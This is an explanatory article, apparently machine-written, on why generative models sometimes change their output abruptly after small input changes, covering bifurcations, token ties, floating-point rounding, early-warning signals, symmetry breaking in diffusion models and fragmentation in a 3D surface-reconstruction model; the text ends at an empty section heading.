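# Abrupt changes in the output of generative models after small changes in input

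## What an abrupt change is and how one can arise

Generative models are computer programs that learn from examples how to produce new text, images or three-dimensional shapes. They usually turn similar inputs into similar outputs. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in a question usually leaves the answer much the same. But sometimes a small change in the input changes the output drastically. In *Meltdown*, Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) studied models that reconstruct a surface from a sparse set of points on it. One arrangement of 400 points on a sphere produced a whole sphere, while another produced a cloud of fragments, typically about 100 of them. The researchers then moved the points gradually from the first arrangement to the second. The output stayed in one piece for a long stretch, then broke up within a very narrow range, so two almost identical sets of points on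 either side of that range gave entirely different results.

An abrupt change is a change in the kind of output, not only its details, that follows a small change in input or internal state. "Small" has to be defined on a stated scale because these changes are measured in different units. For example, a prompt can lose a comma, or a number inside the network can differ in its tenth decimal place. The control parameter is the quantity that an experimenter varies, here how far the points have slid. The order parameter is a single number that summarises which kind of output came out, here the count of separate pieces.

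### What can jump

The sphere example and many image generators use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a shape or an image remains. At each step, a neural network uses the current noisy state and the user's input to compute a slightly cleaner state. Plattner and colleagues tested two models, one that runs for 8 steps and one that runs for 100. If the starting noise is the only source of randomness, the same noise and input always produce the same output.

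A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with logit z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. The program can draw the next token at random according to these probabilities or always take the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so one different token changes the input to every later step.

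A claim that "the output jumped" can therefore refer to the whole distribution of possible outputs, to the single most likely output, or to one random sample. A small edit to the prompt can affect these very differently. Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens at temperature 1, and the edit moves the difference between their logits from +0.001 to −0.001. The probability of the token that was ahead falls from 50.025% to 49.975%, so the distribution barely changes. But the other token is now the most likely one, and greedy decoding may go on to produce a completely different answer. Sampling with the same random number before and after the edit gives a different token in only about 1 in 2,000 cases.

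In the sphere example, the jump occurs in individual samples but not in the average over many samples. When Plattner and colleagues repeated the sweep with 100 different starting noises, they found both whole and fragmented spheres at the same intermediate positions. The share of fragmented spheres rose steadily along the path, and the average number of pieces followed a smooth curve.

### Steepness, basins and bifurcations

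The usual measure of how strongly a function can react to its input is the Lipschitz constant. In the standard definition, which *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states, a function f is L-Lipschitz if

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of inputs x and y, where d is a distance. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that the function allows. A function with a finite constant has no true jumps, but a large constant leaves room for changes that look like one.

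A deep network can easily have a large Lipschitz bound, because the bounds multiply when one function feeds into another. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) applies this rule layer by layer. Thirty-two layers with a constant of 1.5 each have a combined bound of 1.5³², or about 430,000, though a real network may stay far below it. For the transformer, the design behind most language models, no finite constant covers all possible inputs. This is because of self-attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the input. Its bound grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the numbers in it, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Finite constants do exist for inputs of limited size, and any guarantee near a safety threshold that relies on Lipschitz bounds has to start from those.

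A Lipschitz constant measures steepness without explaining it. One explanation comes from processes that run over time towards a resting state, and the simplest useful example is the equation

dx/dt = rx − x³

where x is the state and r is the control parameter. The system rests where the right-hand side is zero. That happens at x = 0 and, if r is positive, also at x = +√r and x = −√r. Whether a resting state is stable depends on the slope of the right-hand side, r − 3x²: a negative slope makes small disturbances shrink and a positive one makes them grow. At x = 0 the slope is r, and at ±√r it is −2r. For r below 0 there is thus one resting state, at zero, and it is stable. For r above 0 the state at zero is unstable and the two outer states are stable. Such a change in the number or stability of resting states is a bifurcation, and this one has the name pitchfork, after the shape of its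 diagram.

As r passes through zero, the two new states grow continuously out of the old one and are still only at ±0.1 when r has reached 0.01. The abrupt change is in how the end state depends on the starting point. At r = 1, a trajectory that starts at +0.001 ends at +1, and one that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. All the starting points that lead to the same end state form a basin, and x = 0 is the boundary between the two basins. Close to the boundary, the distance between two trajectories grows like exp(rt), so at r = 1 it grows about 22,000-fold in 10 time units. After any finite time, the state is still a smooth, though very steep, function of the starting point. It becomes a true jump only if the process runs for ever. A generator runs for a finite number of steps, such as 8 or 100, so if each step is smooth, even a real bifurcation will appear in its output as a steep slope.

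If a constant push ε is added to the pitchfork equation, the system can jump as ε changes. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) analyzes this equation at r = 1, dx/dt = ε + x − x³, and also adds random noise. Without noise, two stable states exist as long as ε lies between about −0.385 and +0.385. As ε rises to the upper limit, the left-hand state meets the unstable state between the two, at x ≈ −0.58, and both vanish. A system that was resting there then moves to the remaining state at x ≈ 1.15. This is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The system stays on the right until ε has fallen to −0.385, so lowering ε a little does not bring it back. Sweeping a control parameter in both directions is therefore a good way to look for a fold.

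### Five sources of an apparent jump

The most ordinary source of an abrupt change is a response that is steep but smooth. The curve 1/(1 + exp(−1000u)) rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while u changes by about 0.0044. Measurements at intervals of 0.1 in u will show a jump, although no resting state has appeared or vanished.

A true bifurcation is harder to establish. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) provides the clearest case in a language model, using an altered set-up. Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed the model the probability-weighted average of all its next-token vectors, instead of the one chosen token used in ordinary generation. The model then becomes a smooth function applied repeatedly to its own output, so its repeating loops and their stability can be computed as in any other such system. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a vector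 added to the model's internal state, and found both folds, where a loop vanishes, and period doublings, where a loop gives way to one twice as long. At four folds, Jones used the model's derivatives to predict, before the test runs, how long the model would stay near a loop that had just vanished. The predictions were right to within one turn of the loop in 42 of 48 cases, and all six misses came from the same fold. This is good evidence that a language model's network can produce real bifurcations, but much weaker evidence that a normal chat reply passes through one, because ordinary generation works with a growing text and discrete tokens.

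Noise can also determine which basin a system ends up in. In the pitchfork equation at r = 1, a system that starts at zero under small random shocks will end near +1 half the time and near −1 the other half. Two runs on the same input can therefore give qualitatively different results, and anyone who compares one run before an edit with one run after it may attribute to the edit a difference that noise caused.

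Greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, can also cause abrupt changes. Even if the logits vary smoothly, the chosen token switches as soon as the top two logits swap order. The gap between these two logits is called the logit margin. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, once in each of two 16-bit number formats. The two outputs diverged on 59 problems. The median margin at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two leading tokens were exactly tied. At comparable steps in problems where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

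The remaining source is finite numerical precision. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0. The order of addition varies with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of these settings with greedy decoding. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems had a standard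 deviation across the combinations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by more than three points, but the difference between the formats is still clear.

Rounding and ties often act together, with rounding making a small change that the tie turns into a different token. But rounding also produces a fragmented pattern of winning tokens that a tie alone would not. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, took an input at which a model's two leading tokens were nearly tied, shifted it by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions on a fine grid, and recorded which token won at each point. They found that about 16% of neighbouring grid cells had different winning tokens and that the grid broke into roughly 800 separate patches, whereas smooth logits would have divided so small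 a grid into a few regions with clean borders.

### Telling the sources apart

Each source reacts in its own way when an experimenter refines the measurement.

| Source of the jump | Finer steps in the input | Repeated runs on one input | Higher numerical precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep but smooth response | The jump spreads into a slope | No difference | No difference |
| Bifurcation | The jump stays at one critical value and narrows as the process runs longer | The critical value stays put | No difference, unless the process is chaotic |
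| Noise that picks a basin | The switching point differs from run to run | Both kinds of output appear | No difference |
| Tie between tokens | The jump stays, and the logit margin passes through zero there | Under random sampling, the proportions change smoothly | The jump stays but may shift slightly |
| Rounding | Flat stretches and scattered small jumps appear | Outputs vary with hardware or batch size | The jumps shrink or vanish |

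The precision test can mislead if only part of the computation is made more precise. Du and colleagues recomputed only the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, and only when the margin was below 0.001. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but extending the 32-bit computation to earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%. Yuan and colleagues report near-perfect reproducibility from doing all the arithmetic in 32-bit. In chaotic processes, any difference keeps growing, so extra digits only delay the separation. Jones ran feedback loops in 64-bit arithmetic, and changing only the batch layout still altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model, compared with 7 out of 192 periodic ones.

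Another test is to enlarge the system, which helps distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, two terms that people often use loosely. A phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of many parts that becomes sharp only as the system grows without limit. A crossover is also steep and can look the same at any one size, but it stays smooth however large the system grows. The theoretical paper *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives an example of a phase transition. In its model of texts from random grammars, the change between regimes is gradual in every finite system and sharp only in the limit.

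*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a proper test for a phase transition. Grokking is the sudden onset of generalisation in a network long after it has memorised its training examples. Bi and colleagues trained small transformers of a fixed design to add numbers modulo a prime p, and treated p as the size of the system. Their control parameter was the fraction of all possible sums that the network trained on, and their order parameter measured how far the network's internal activity had concentrated in a few directions. With larger primes the change became sharper, and the curves of a standard statistic for different sizes crossed near a common fraction, around 0.4. The peak fluctuations also kept growing with size, whereas in a crossover they would have levelled off. These results count against a simple crossover, although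 the largest prime was 397 and Bi and colleagues could not settle whether the order parameter changes continuously. The study concerns training rather than generation, but claims about generation also need tests at several sizes, because a steep curve from one language model of one size cannot establish a phase transition.

### Critical slowing down

One could forecast the jump at a bifurcation if a warning sign preceded it. The classic candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the bifurcation. In the pitchfork equation with r below zero, a small disturbance decays like exp(rt), so it shrinks to about a third of its size in time 1/|r|. This takes one time unit at r = −1 and 100 time units at r = −0.01. At r = 0 the linear recovery rate is zero.

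If a system with recovery rate α is under constant small random shocks of strength σ, the variance of its state is approximately σ²/(2α), and the correlation between two measurements a time Δ apart is exp(−αΔ). As recovery slows and α approaches zero, the variance grows without bound and the correlation approaches 1. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use this to forecast a jump. As a steadily drifting parameter nears a fold, α² falls linearly in time, and the jump is predicted for the moment the line reaches zero. The method needs slow drift, weak noise, a reliable estimate of α and a trend that will continue. Ashwin and colleagues stress that a very good fit to past data does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

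Many jumps involve no loss of stability. Research on tipping points, as Chekroun and Lucarini summarise it, distinguishes jumps by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the resting state disappears or becomes unstable. In noise-induced tipping, it stays stable, but a large enough fluctuation carries the system out of that state's basin of attraction. In shock-induced tipping, a single finite push does the same.

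In their equation with the constant push ε, two systems can recover from a disturbance almost equally fast but differ greatly in their risk of escape. At ε = 0.2, about halfway to the fold, a disturbance around the left-hand state shrinks to about a third in 0.76 time units. The escape rate depends exponentially on the height of the barrier between the basins divided by σ². Their formula gives one escape in roughly 8,000 time units for σ = 0.15 and one in roughly 70 million for σ = 0.1. The recovery rate is practically the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to judge the risk of escape. Near the fold, the recovery rate falls like δ^(1/2) and the barrier height like δ^(3/2), where δ is the remaining distance to the critical value.

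Of these causes, a shock may be the most relevant to generative models. Editing a prompt usually moves the process to a new starting point in one step, rather than through slow drift. How quickly the old state recovered from disturbances has little bearing on which side of a basin boundary the new starting point is on.

False alarms also occur. Chekroun and Lucarini examined a two-variable system whose recovery rates are constant by construction. When they slowly changed another parameter, the variance rose by three orders of magnitude and the correlation between successive measurements reached 0.9997, a stronger warning than a real approach to a fold produces. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) gives a simpler cause. Variance and correlation can both rise in a purely linear system if the noise is itself correlated and changes over time. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026)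 therefore recommends studying recovery, escape and spatial organisation separately instead of expecting one indicator to cover all three.

Warning signs can also fail to appear. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider an observer who measures a mixture of two variables, one that is losing stability and one that fluctuates steadily. The variance of the mixture is the sum of a growing term and a constant one. If the constant term is large, the growth becomes detectable only very near the bifurcation, and the observer will think the system is further from tipping than it is. They conclude that the absence of a warning is not evidence of safety. This matters for neural networks, whose internal state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each position, so a measurement along the wrong direction could miss the change almost entirely.

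A tie between tokens has no resting state, so there is no recovery rate to measure. The logit margin is the natural quantity to watch, and it is available at every step of generation. Margins below 0.001 were rare in the experiments of Du and colleagues, occurring at 0.7 to 1.4% of steps. A small margin shows that a slight change in the logits could change the token, but whether the other token would lead to a different kind of answer depends on the text that follows it.

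## How a diffusion model commits to one kind of output

A diffusion model starts from noise that contains no picture and ends with, for example, a horse or a car. At some point during the run, small disturbances stop affecting which of the two it produces. The pitchfork equation describes the essentials of this process, in which one resting state loses its stability and two others replace it. In a diffusion model, the control parameter is the amount of remaining noise. For the smallest possible dataset, the whole calculation fits on a page.

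### Two data points

Suppose the data consist of two numbers, +1 and −1, in equal shares. Adding Gaussian noise with variance v to one of them gives a noisy value x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−2x/v))

The average of the two possible originals, weighted by their probabilities, is tanh(x/v). This is the best guess of the original that a network can make from x. The score is the direction that raises the probability of x, and it points from x towards the best guess:

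score = (−x + tanh(x/v)) / v

A trained network approximates this function. The sampler, the program that generates the output, starts at a large v, where x is almost pure noise, and follows the score as v falls to zero.

The score is zero at the midpoint, x = 0, and its slope there is (1 − v)/v². While v is above 1, the slope is negative and the score pulls a nearby x back to the midpoint. Once v falls below 1, the slope is positive and the score pushes x away. Two new resting points, the nonzero solutions of x = tanh(x/v), then move out from the midpoint. They are at ±0.53 when v = 0.9 and ±0.96 when v = 0.5, and they approach the data points as the noise vanishes.

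Many samplers use no randomness beyond the starting noise. In such a noise-free sampler, x changes with v according to dx/dv = −score/2. To first order, a small offset δ from the midpoint then obeys

dδ/dv = −δ (1 − v) / (2v²)

Integrating from 1 down to v gives the growth of the offset:

δ(v) / δ(1) = √v · exp((1/v − 1)/2)

| Noise variance v | Slope of the score at the midpoint | Growth of a small offset since v = 1 |
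|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 380 | about 3,000 |

The instability begins at v = 1, but most of the growth comes much later. The formula holds only while the offset is small compared with v, which is roughly the width of the zone where tanh(x/v) switches from −1 to +1. Two runs that are at +0.0001 and −0.0001 when v = 1 have reached only about ±0.003 when v = 0.1. They leave the zone before v reaches 0.05 and end at +1 and −1.

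In this example, a run with no noise added after the start never crosses the midpoint, so the sign of the starting noise determines the result. Disturbances near the midpoint shrink while v is above 1 and grow once it falls below 1. An offset at v = 100, for instance, shrinks to about a sixth of its size by v = 1.

Other samplers add fresh noise at every step. With an exact score, the chance that such a run ends at +1 is the Bayes probability given above. For a run at x = 0.5, this is 52% when v = 10, 73% when v = 1 and 99.995% when v = 0.1. The run commits gradually and can still change sides for some time after the midpoint has become unstable.

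### Symmetry breaking and the speciation time

Physicists call this pattern spontaneous symmetry breaking. The equations are symmetric between the two outcomes, but every run ends in one of them. Raya and Ambrogioni identified it in diffusion models in 2023. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) works out the correspondence with magnets. The condition x = tanh(x/v) is also the equation for the magnetisation in the Curie–Weiss model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, with v in place of temperature. When a magnet cools below its critical temperature, it becomes magnetised in one direction, and random fluctuations determine which. In Ambrogioni's analogous example for images, a random patch of green at the bottom of a noisy image can spread to the rest and produce a forest.

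The two-point calculation can be extended to estimate the noise level at which the choice happens for real images. In any direction, the slope of the score is (C/v − 1)/v, where C is the variance of the original data point in that direction, given the current noisy state. At the midpoint of the two-point example, the original is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so C = 1 and the threshold is v = 1. At high noise, the noisy state contains little information about the original, so C is close to the variance of the whole dataset in that direction. The first direction to become unstable is therefore the one in which the data vary most. The variance in that direction, Λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, and the instability begins when v has fallen to about Λ.

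Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, used this criterion to define a speciation time. In their version of the noising process, the data shrink by a factor exp(−t) while the variance of the noise approaches 1, so the condition becomes

Λ exp(−2t_S) = 1, or t_S = ½ ln Λ

Time t is measured from the clean data, so the sampler starts at large t and moves toward zero. A run can still end in either class while t is well above t_S, but the class no longer changes once t is well below t_S. The sampler then fills in the features of that class.

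Biroli and colleagues measured commitment directly with a cloning test. They ran the sampler down to time t, made two copies of the state, continued each with independent noise and recorded whether both ended in the same class. The probability of agreement is one half if the copies are made very early in generation and approaches 1 if they are made late. They applied the test to two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions whose separation grows like √d, which gives a speciation time t_S of ½ ln d. When they plotted agreement against t/t_S, the curves became steeper as d increased and crossed at an agreement of about 77.5%. In the limit of infinite d the curve is a step, so speciation is a phase transition in the strict sense.

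The change gets sharper as the number of dimensions d grows only when time is measured as t/t_S. Measured in t, it always takes about one unit, however large d is. Its relative width shrinks because t_S grows with the logarithm of d, so going from a thousand dimensions to a million only halves that width. For an image generator of realistic size, it is therefore safer to describe the change as a steep crossover.

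Biroli and colleagues also tested the theory on image models, using subsets of MNIST's handwritten digits and of the photographs in CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN, and report that the results agreed with the predictions. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that the covariance of the training images, computed without looking inside the network, can indicate when a model will choose between two classes. The simple formula assumes that one large eigenvalue separates those classes.

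In the same analysis, Biroli and colleagues describe a later commitment, which they call collapse. If the network has learned the exact score of its finite training set, every run eventually falls into the basin of one training image and reproduces it. Avoiding this with an exact score would require a dataset that grows exponentially with the dimension. Practical models avoid it because their learned score is smoother than the exact one. In *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, Lu and Tang (2026) derived general criteria for the speciation and collapse times. They found that adding a rotating component to the noising process can shift the speciation time but leaves the collapse time unchanged. Their numerical experiments on mixtures of Gaussians support this.

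### Growth at the boundary between modes

Real classes have a width, which limits how far small differences can grow. Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, derived the growth for two equal Gaussian clusters centred at +a and −a. If σ² is the total variance of each cluster, including the added noise, and R = a²/σ², then a small offset at the midpoint grows by the factor

exp(½ [R − 1 − ln R])

between the onset of the instability, at R = 1, and any later moment. Two exact data points are the special case a = 1 and σ² = v. As the noise vanishes, σ² falls only to the cluster's own variance, so R has a maximum. For clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and centres at ±3, R reaches 9 and the total growth is about 18-fold. Doubling the distance to ±6 gives R = 36 and a growth of several million, because the exponent is roughly R/2.

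The title of Sarkar's paper refers to shock waves. Sarkar shows that the score obeys the Burgers equation, a simple model of how shocks form in a fluid. As the noise falls, the transition between the two clusters narrows to a width of σ²/a. It becomes a true discontinuity only if the clusters have no width, and for any real dataset the exact score stays smooth.

The result also extends beyond Gaussian clusters. The noisy distribution can be split into any two groups, with a boundary where both are equally probable. The slope of the score across this boundary is the sum of a background term and κ²/4, where κ is the rate at which the log-odds between the groups change with distance from the boundary. The background term usually pulls neighbouring runs together, while κ²/4 always pushes them apart. The two groups form separate peaks along the line across the boundary exactly when the sum is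 positive.

An error in the learned score has the same effect as a small displacement, so the instability magnifies it too. A network that is slightly wrong near a boundary can send a run to the wrong class, but the same error in the middle of a basin would fade. Sarkar checked the formulas numerically on Gaussian mixtures and one non-Gaussian distribution with two peaks. No one has yet measured how large the magnification is in a trained image model.

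### Unequal classes

The symmetric pitchfork is a special case. If 60% of the data are at +1 and 40% at −1, the best guess becomes tanh(x/v + ½ ln 1.5), and the single resting point moves smoothly towards +1 as the noise falls and stays stable throughout. A second stable point appears at x ≈ −0.57, together with an unstable one, only when v has fallen to about 0.67. By then the original resting point is at +0.92. This is a fold, like the one in the pitchfork equation with a constant push.

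*The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2025) describes the same change for two data points when other points nearby disturb the balance between them. In the language of phase transitions, this change is first-order because the new state appears at a finite distance from the old one. The symmetric case is second-order because the new states grow continuously out of the old one.

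The question is open for discrete diffusion models, which generate text, graphs or black-and-white images by undoing random changes of symbols. In *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) analysed strings of +1 and −1 from two classes. They found a second-order transition and essentially the same criterion as for continuous data. Speciation happens when Λ times the square of the surviving signal equals 1. Simulations and trained models supported the predicted times. However, they note that unequal classes act like an external magnetic field and may allow a first-order transition. They left this field out of the calculation because they judged it weak near the speciation time, so their result does not rule out a first-order jump.

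When the classes are unequal, "speciation time" can refer to different events. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes three: a sample commits to a class, the distribution's original peak becomes unstable, and new peaks appear elsewhere. For two equal Gaussian clusters, all three happen at the same time. In the 60/40 example, a new peak appears, but the original one never becomes unstable.

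Garnier-Brun and colleagues then studied data with clusters inside clusters, drawn from a random high-dimensional landscape. A run first settles into one of the coarsest groups and then into ever finer ones, over noise levels that can span orders of magnitude. In this model, each sample does commit at about the time its branch gets its own basin. If the landscape has only short-range correlations, this sequence reduces to a single first-order transition.

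The error of the best guess, averaged over samples, starts to fall earlier in the run than the point at which a typical sample commits. This is because most of the average error comes from the small share of samples that face an evenly balanced choice. Estimating the time of commitment from an averaged loss curve would therefore give a time that is too early for most samples.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also modelled the imperfection in a score as weak extra noise and found that it moves probability from the centres of the basins to the walls between them, where the best guess is a blend of the competing outputs. An exact score later pulls much of the excess back into the basins, but they suspect that a trained network does so less reliably. All of this rests on scaling arguments and calculations rather than on trained models.

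### Do typical samples come near the unstable point?

A serious objection to explaining real image generators by what happens at an unstable midpoint is that practically no run comes close to that point. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. With noise of variance 1 in each, the state is about √3072 ≈ 55 from the centre of the noise, and almost always between 53 and 58. Stančević and Ambrogioni raise this objection themselves and conclude that a purely local analysis leaves the behaviour of typical runs unclear.

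They respond by averaging the divergence of the score over all the states that the sampler visits. The divergence is the sum of the score's slopes in all directions, and it measures whether neighbouring runs spread out or draw together. If the dataset held a single point, the divergence would be −D/v in D dimensions, because every run would head for the same place. With more than one data point, the average divergence is higher by the average remaining variance of the original, summed over all directions and divided by v².

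Half of this excess is the rate at which uncertainty about the final output changes with v. In the two-point example, this rate adds up over all noise levels to exactly one bit, the choice between +1 and −1. Branching can therefore be measured in ordinary runs. The remaining variance is also the error of a perfect denoiser, so the excess can be estimated from the training loss of a good network. But because the excess is an average, it cannot identify which runs were close to a boundary.

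Stančević and Ambrogioni therefore also look at how much the uncertainty differs between runs. The variance of the uncertainty peaks partway through generation, when some runs have committed to a class and others have not. It is low at the start, when no run has committed, and at the end, when all have. For Gaussian mixtures, the peak sharpens around the speciation time as the dimension grows, but only under the noising process of Biroli and colleagues, in which the data shrink as noise is added. If noise is added without shrinking the data, the peak does not sharpen in this way. This possible warning sign inside the model thus depends on the choice of noising process, which has little to do with the classes.

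A geometric answer to the objection seems stronger. The boundary between two classes is a surface, and a state can be 55 units from the midpoint and still lie on it. Biroli and colleagues project the state onto the line that joins the centres of the two clusters. The position along this line follows its own equation of motion, in a landscape whose single valley splits into two. The thousands of other directions contribute only noise that is the same for both classes. Typical runs stay far from the unstable point, but along the line, which is the only direction that matters for the choice, many are close to the boundary when the valley splits.

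### Why some steepness is unavoidable

One might hope to train a generator that has no steep places. A theorem by Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, limits that hope. It applies to any generator that turns Gaussian noise into an output through one fixed function with a finite Lipschitz constant L. If the outputs are to follow a mixture of two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation s and a distance D between their centres, then

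L ≥ s · exp(D² / (8s²))

For clusters centred at +1 and −1, the minimum is about 3.7 if s is 0.5 and about 745 if s is 0.25. Unequal clusters lower this minimum somewhat.

A continuous function that maps some starting noise to one cluster and some to another must also map some noise to the gap between them. To put very little probability in the gap, the function has to cross it within a very thin slice of the noise. The proof uses the known result that a surface dividing Gaussian noise into two parts of given probability cannot have arbitrarily little probability near it.

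If the gap between the two groups of data is empty, no finite L gives an exact fit. Salmona and colleagues also give a lower bound on the error of an approximate fit. With two equal groups a distance of 2 apart and L = 10, there is always some set of outputs whose probability is wrong by at least 4 percentage points.

A whole noise-free diffusion sampler also maps starting noise to output, so the bound applies to it. In one dimension, the sampler meets the bound exactly. For clusters at ±1 with s = 0.25, extending the growth calculation back to the starting noise gives a slope of 745 at the midpoint. No single network call needs to be nearly that steep. The slope of the best guess at the midpoint never exceeds about 4.5 at any noise level, and the sampler reaches 745 by applying many moderate steps in sequence.

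Trained networks seem to behave similarly. Salmona and colleagues compared diffusion models with two older, single-pass types of generator, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. The older types had difficulty fitting well-separated modes, while the diffusion models appeared to fit them with a relatively small Lipschitz constant in the score network. A low constant in the score network is therefore not evidence that the complete generator's output changes gradually with its input. The bound also applies directly to networks that imitate a diffusion model in one step, because all the steepness has to be in that single network.

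The theorem means that a model that produces clearly different kinds of output must have a steep boundary in the space of starting noise, so such a boundary is not in itself a sign of bad training. The theorem applies only to the noise and sets no minimum for how strongly the output responds to a changed prompt or other conditioning input.

### Intervening only while the model binds two concepts

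If a model makes a choice within a limited part of the run, a correction should work best during that part. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, using images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained models on a restricted set of digit pairs and then asked for eight pairs missing from the training data, such as a 2 next to an 8. A classifier checked each digit separately, and an image counted as correct only if both were right.

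The experiment compared two forms of guidance, a technique that runs the network with and without a label and exaggerates the difference. Joint guidance supplies both digit labels together and needs two network calls per step. Decomposed guidance computes the effect of each label separately and adds them, which needs three calls. When Doan and colleagues used one method for the whole run, the diffusion model produced 323 wrong images out of 2,400 with joint guidance and 171 with decomposed guidance.

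They then used decomposed guidance only within a short window, with joint guidance for the rest of the run, and varied the window's position. For the diffusion model, the best window was the first 15% of steps. Using decomposed guidance there raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from 87.2%, which is most of the gain from using it throughout. They repeated the test with flow matching, a related method in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. The best window was then between 10% and 25% of the run, and the gain was at most 1.1 points, from a baseline of 94.2%.

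The saving in computation is modest. With three calls in 15% of the steps and two in the rest, the average is 2.15 calls per step, 28% fewer than with decomposed guidance throughout. The result is more interesting as evidence about timing, because a correction applied in a small part of the run had nearly as much effect as one applied throughout. A general theory of such narrow decision windows also covers language models.

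It is less clear whether this window is a bifurcation. Doan and colleagues call it one, but they located it by comparing the two guidance directions and the resulting accuracy, and did not test whether any resting state was stable. They also describe the two directions as nearly identical at the beginning and end of the run and very different in the middle, although the best window for the diffusion model was at the beginning. These findings are compatible if a small push decides the outcome before the model commits to one kind of output, and a larger push comes too late. In that case, how much the directions differ is a poor guide to when an intervention will work.

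They attribute the diffusion model's earlier window to its random dynamics, since flow matching is deterministic. But their diffusion experiments use DDIM, which is also a deterministic sampler. A simpler explanation may be that the two methods remove noise on different schedules, so the first 15% of steps covers a different range of noise levels in each. Plotting both results against noise level instead of step number would test this.

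## A 3D reconstruction model whose output breaks into pieces

A laser scanner or depth camera measures separate points on an object, and software must infer the surface between them. When the points are sparse, many different surfaces fit them. Recent systems therefore use diffusion models that have learned from millions of shapes what real surfaces look like. Plattner and colleagues studied two such models, and they name surgical navigation and autonomous driving among the uses where a wrong surface could do harm. They call the break-up of the surface into fragments "Meltdown". It is unusually easy to measure, because an experimenter can move the points by any distance and count the resulting pieces.

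### Two models and one sweep

*Wavelet Latent Diffusion (WaLa)* (Sanghi, Khani and colleagues, 2024) describes the first model, which has about one billion parameters. It represents a shape as a distance field, a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 numbers. Each number gives the distance from one grid point to the surface, with opposite signs inside and outside, so the surface lies where the field is zero. One network compresses these 16.8 million numbers to 6,912, a diffusion model generates the compressed version, and another network expands it. *Make-A-Shape* (Hui, Sanghi and colleagues, 2024) describes the second model, which has no separate compression network and directly generates a selected part of the shape data.

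In both models, an encoder turns the points into a list of vectors. The denoising network then uses these vectors through cross-attention, an operation that brings information from a separate input into the state the network is denoising. WaLa applies cross-attention in each of its 32 blocks at every denoising step.

For the sweep with WaLa, Plattner and colleagues spread 400 points almost perfectly evenly over a sphere of radius 1, with neighbours about 0.19 apart. They made a second arrangement by moving every point by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, and putting it back on the sphere. They then slid each point along the surface from its first position to its second as the control parameter ρ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Each step moved a typical point by about 0.006, or 3% of the spacing between neighbours. Every point stayed exactly on the sphere,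 so the input contained no measurement error and only the evenness of the coverage changed.

The number of connected pieces can be a misleading order parameter because it is always a whole number, so even a single thin break would raise it from 1 to 2. But here it jumps to about 100. In one set of runs, the broken spheres averaged 145 pieces and had about 129,500 surface triangles, compared with about 513,000 for the whole spheres, so roughly three quarters of the surface had disappeared.

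### What a search for failures can show

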